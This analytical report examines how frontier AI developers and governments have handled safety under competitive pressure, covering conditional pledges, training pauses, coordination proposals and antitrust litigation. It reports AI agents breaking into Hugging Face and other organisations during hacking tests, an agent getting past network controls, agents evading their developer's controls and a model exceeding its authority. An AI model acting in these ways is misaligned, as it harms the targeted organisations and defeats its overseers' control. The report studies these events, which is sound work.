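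Gan finds that complete openness would have an unexpected benefit, leading labs to choose the same pace as under a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others. Each lab would then face the whole danger that its own work created. Actual open releases are far from this ideal, since companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can use what they publish.

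A leader could also share only part of its technology in return for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that don't build nuclear weapons.

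Paying the weaker state in cash would be less reliable than sharing knowledge. The weaker state can take an upfront payment and keep racing, while a leader paying in instalments will stop once it is too far ahead for the other state to compete. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker state able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can work even when neither side can fully check the other's actions.

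When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between the states is moderate. A state that has almost caught up would rather try to win, while one that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share. The leader must also be able to separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge, which is hard because AI has so many uses.

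## What costs have AI developers and governments accepted for safety?

In 2026 several frontier developers stopped training runs, held back models and asked governments to regulate them. Asking for regulation requires little sacrifice from a company, while a delay can reduce its revenue and let competitors get ahead. So far AI companies have mostly made conditional promises or taken precautions that also protect themselves. A few of their delays were probably expensive, though outsiders can't tell how expensive.

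### Promises with conditions

Large AI developers publish policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

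Its main rivals have similar clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's use of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

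Such clauses make sense in an assurance game, where a company that is careful alone falls behind its rivals and prevents little harm. They may also deter a rival from relaxing its safeguards if it knows that others would then be free to follow. But the clauses work only if companies can see each other's safeguards. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Two companies with such clauses could both relax their safeguards because of a false rumour about one of them.

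In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic will never have to honour its first offer to slow down, because at least one rival will always refuse. Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, but it could still be useful to a rival that would slow down if another developer did too.

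### What did the pauses cost?

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
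|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Agents that evaded its controls |
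| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past network controls on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

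OpenAI said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. This is plausible, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the week OpenAI stopped. But OpenAI itself got some of the benefit of each pause, which gave it selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and official inquiries, and few customers want a model that ignores the limits they set.

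Anthropic's later delay is harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one, while smaller research projects continued.

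Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. He estimated that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week stop the year before. Anthropic lost less because its stop was only partial.

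Anthropic also gets much of the benefit. It is using the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Better security protects the public from anyone who might steal a dangerous model, but a company would want to protect its most valuable property anyway. Research on making models behave as intended is closer to a public good, if Anthropic publishes it.

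Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. According to the same post, Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, this is some evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. The delay didn't affect its existing products, and it released new versions of two models on 9 November.

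Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't show that the delay had no cost. According to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. Investors who had read the prospectus would also have known about the delay before trading began on 19 November.

Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

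Anthropic also pays for outside scrutiny. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. At $200 million a year, this is a large sum for an inspection programme but about a quarter of 1 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. The contract also makes the evaluator financially dependent on the company it evaluates.

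### Trying to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't yet ask anyone to do so. They said that competition kept each company and country from slowing alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which players in an assurance game need.

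Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
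2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They would help rivals check any later promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything themselves.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Neither reply committed a company to anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. He had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

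The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Sam Altman as saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that the cost would be worth it. It also reports that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting limits for everyone.

American competition law makes such cooperation risky. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust exemption for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown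 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

The plaintiffs want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. Companies in an assurance game would use public statements of this kind to reassure one another, so the suit makes the easiest form of cooperation riskier, and an explicit agreement with penalties for cheating riskier still. Competition law also limited how far chemical companies could discipline each other.

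The government offered companies a different forum, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed on 29 September. They met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

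Hiring an auditor and forming a committee are small costs for companies of this size. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and nobody can fine a company that misses a deadline. Outside certification did little for safety in the chemical industry, where members faced few consequences, and the accord has the same weakness.

Two companies have since shared data they would normally keep secret. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He proposed that developers commit not to push loss below a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in response on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This kind of openness makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

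Kaplan points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the limit, for example with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They would support a limit on loss as one measure among several.

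On 30 November both companies called for stronger rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and limits on capability that rise only as safety improves. Under his proposal, regulators could block a company from training a model or using it, even internally.

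One of Amodei's proposals allows a rare comparison between what a company will do alone and what it will do if its rivals must do the same. He suggested that the law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety research. It is therefore volunteering for about a fifth of the delay it would accept as a common rule. The European Union made a similar offer on climate in 2007, but it was willing to make two thirds of its proposed cut alone.

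### What governments have accepted

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow its own companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A theory of relative gains would predict both reactions from two leading rivals.

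On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Amodei's first essay had ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a limit on how fast AI can improve itself; and a limit on the overall pace of development. As announced, the dialogue includes none of these. It requires little of either side, because reporting an accident doesn't mean giving up a capability.

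Even so, the channel could change what the governments want. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In one version, the leader would pause, but the follower would use the pause to catch up. The follower changes course if it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, but restricting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. News of serious accidents might therefore do more to restrain a rival than export controls would.

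ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies kept training but held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead. These are one analyst's estimates, but they suggest that officials who expect China to continue at full speed overstate how much the United States would lose by slowing down alone.

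The American lead may still be too short. Amodei estimated it at six to twelve months, but thought it could take an extra year or two of safety work to greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably a deal with China. If so, even a government willing to use its whole lead for safety work couldn't do enough alone.

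Laws on AI impose costs on a government's own companies, and the European Union has postponed some of its requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. Most of the people at risk from these uses live in Europe, so Europe would have kept most of the benefits, and free riding by other countries doesn't explain the postponement well. American governments have similarly neglected flood defences that would mostly have protected their own residents.

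Some American states have been more willing to act. California, where several frontier developers are based, passed a law in 2025 that requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois has adopted a law on audits, but it gives up less than California because most of the companies that would pay for the audits are based elsewhere. A state in that position can protect its residents largely at other people's expense, whereas the usual problem with shared safety is that whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

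### Why did the companies act?

Self-protection best fits the timing of OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and stopped again after an agent evaded its controls. But an incident doesn't always lead to a costly response, and AI developers may be reacting to publicity as much as to danger. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

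Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A company that only wants to protect itself has reason to fix a fault that embarrassed it before returning to full speed, but not to pause because a rival had an accident. A costly pause at a company with no recent incident would therefore be good evidence of a broader motive. Anthropic's six-week delay comes close, but the company emphasized preventing theft, so self-protection could also explain it.

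Reciprocity explains the exchange of information better than it explains the delays. OpenAI took only days to match Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and Anthropic shared a loss curve within weeks of OpenAI sharing one. But Anthropic released a model in the week that OpenAI stopped training, and two more in November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic might have postponed pretraining in response to OpenAI's restraint, since the prospectus that mentioned the postponement appeared a month later. In that case, Anthropic should be more willing to extend the delay in January if OpenAI is still holding back than if it has returned to full speed.

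Berkowitz suggests that companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't choose. In September, 51 days before the elections, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. If fear of Congress were the main motive, companies should have become quieter after the elections. But four weeks after the vote, Amodei asked for stricter rules than before. This is only weak evidence against Berkowitz's explanation, because a new Congress would take office in January. In June, before the July incidents, Amodei had also complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politicians were too slow to act on AI.

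The most hostile explanation is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, also observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

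Both companies have since partly met Sacks's challenge. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within two weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic's delay showed that it believed in the rules it was proposing. Sacks could reply that these steps were short and that the companies chose when to end them.

The companies' proposals are better evidence of their motives than their apparent sincerity. Mandatory audits and evaluators burden small companies most, so they favour incumbents. A limit on capability has the opposite effect, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A company seeking protection from competitors should therefore support the audits and oppose the limit, but Amodei asked for both. He also opposed a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, although a company trying to shield itself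 would probably want both protections. The requests companies' lobbyists make when Congress drafts a bill will be stronger evidence than an essay.

These explanations give little weight to the companies' own employees. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and many of them worry about safety. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the company to halt GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that attracts or keeps better staff by being careful gets a private reward for contributing to a public good, and such rewards are one of Olson's two remedies for free riding. This motive should weaken as AI takes over more of the researchers' work.

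If embedded evaluators recorded when each company had planned to train and release its models, and when it actually did, outsiders could see how long each delay was and whether it followed an incident, a rival's decision or a vote in Congress.
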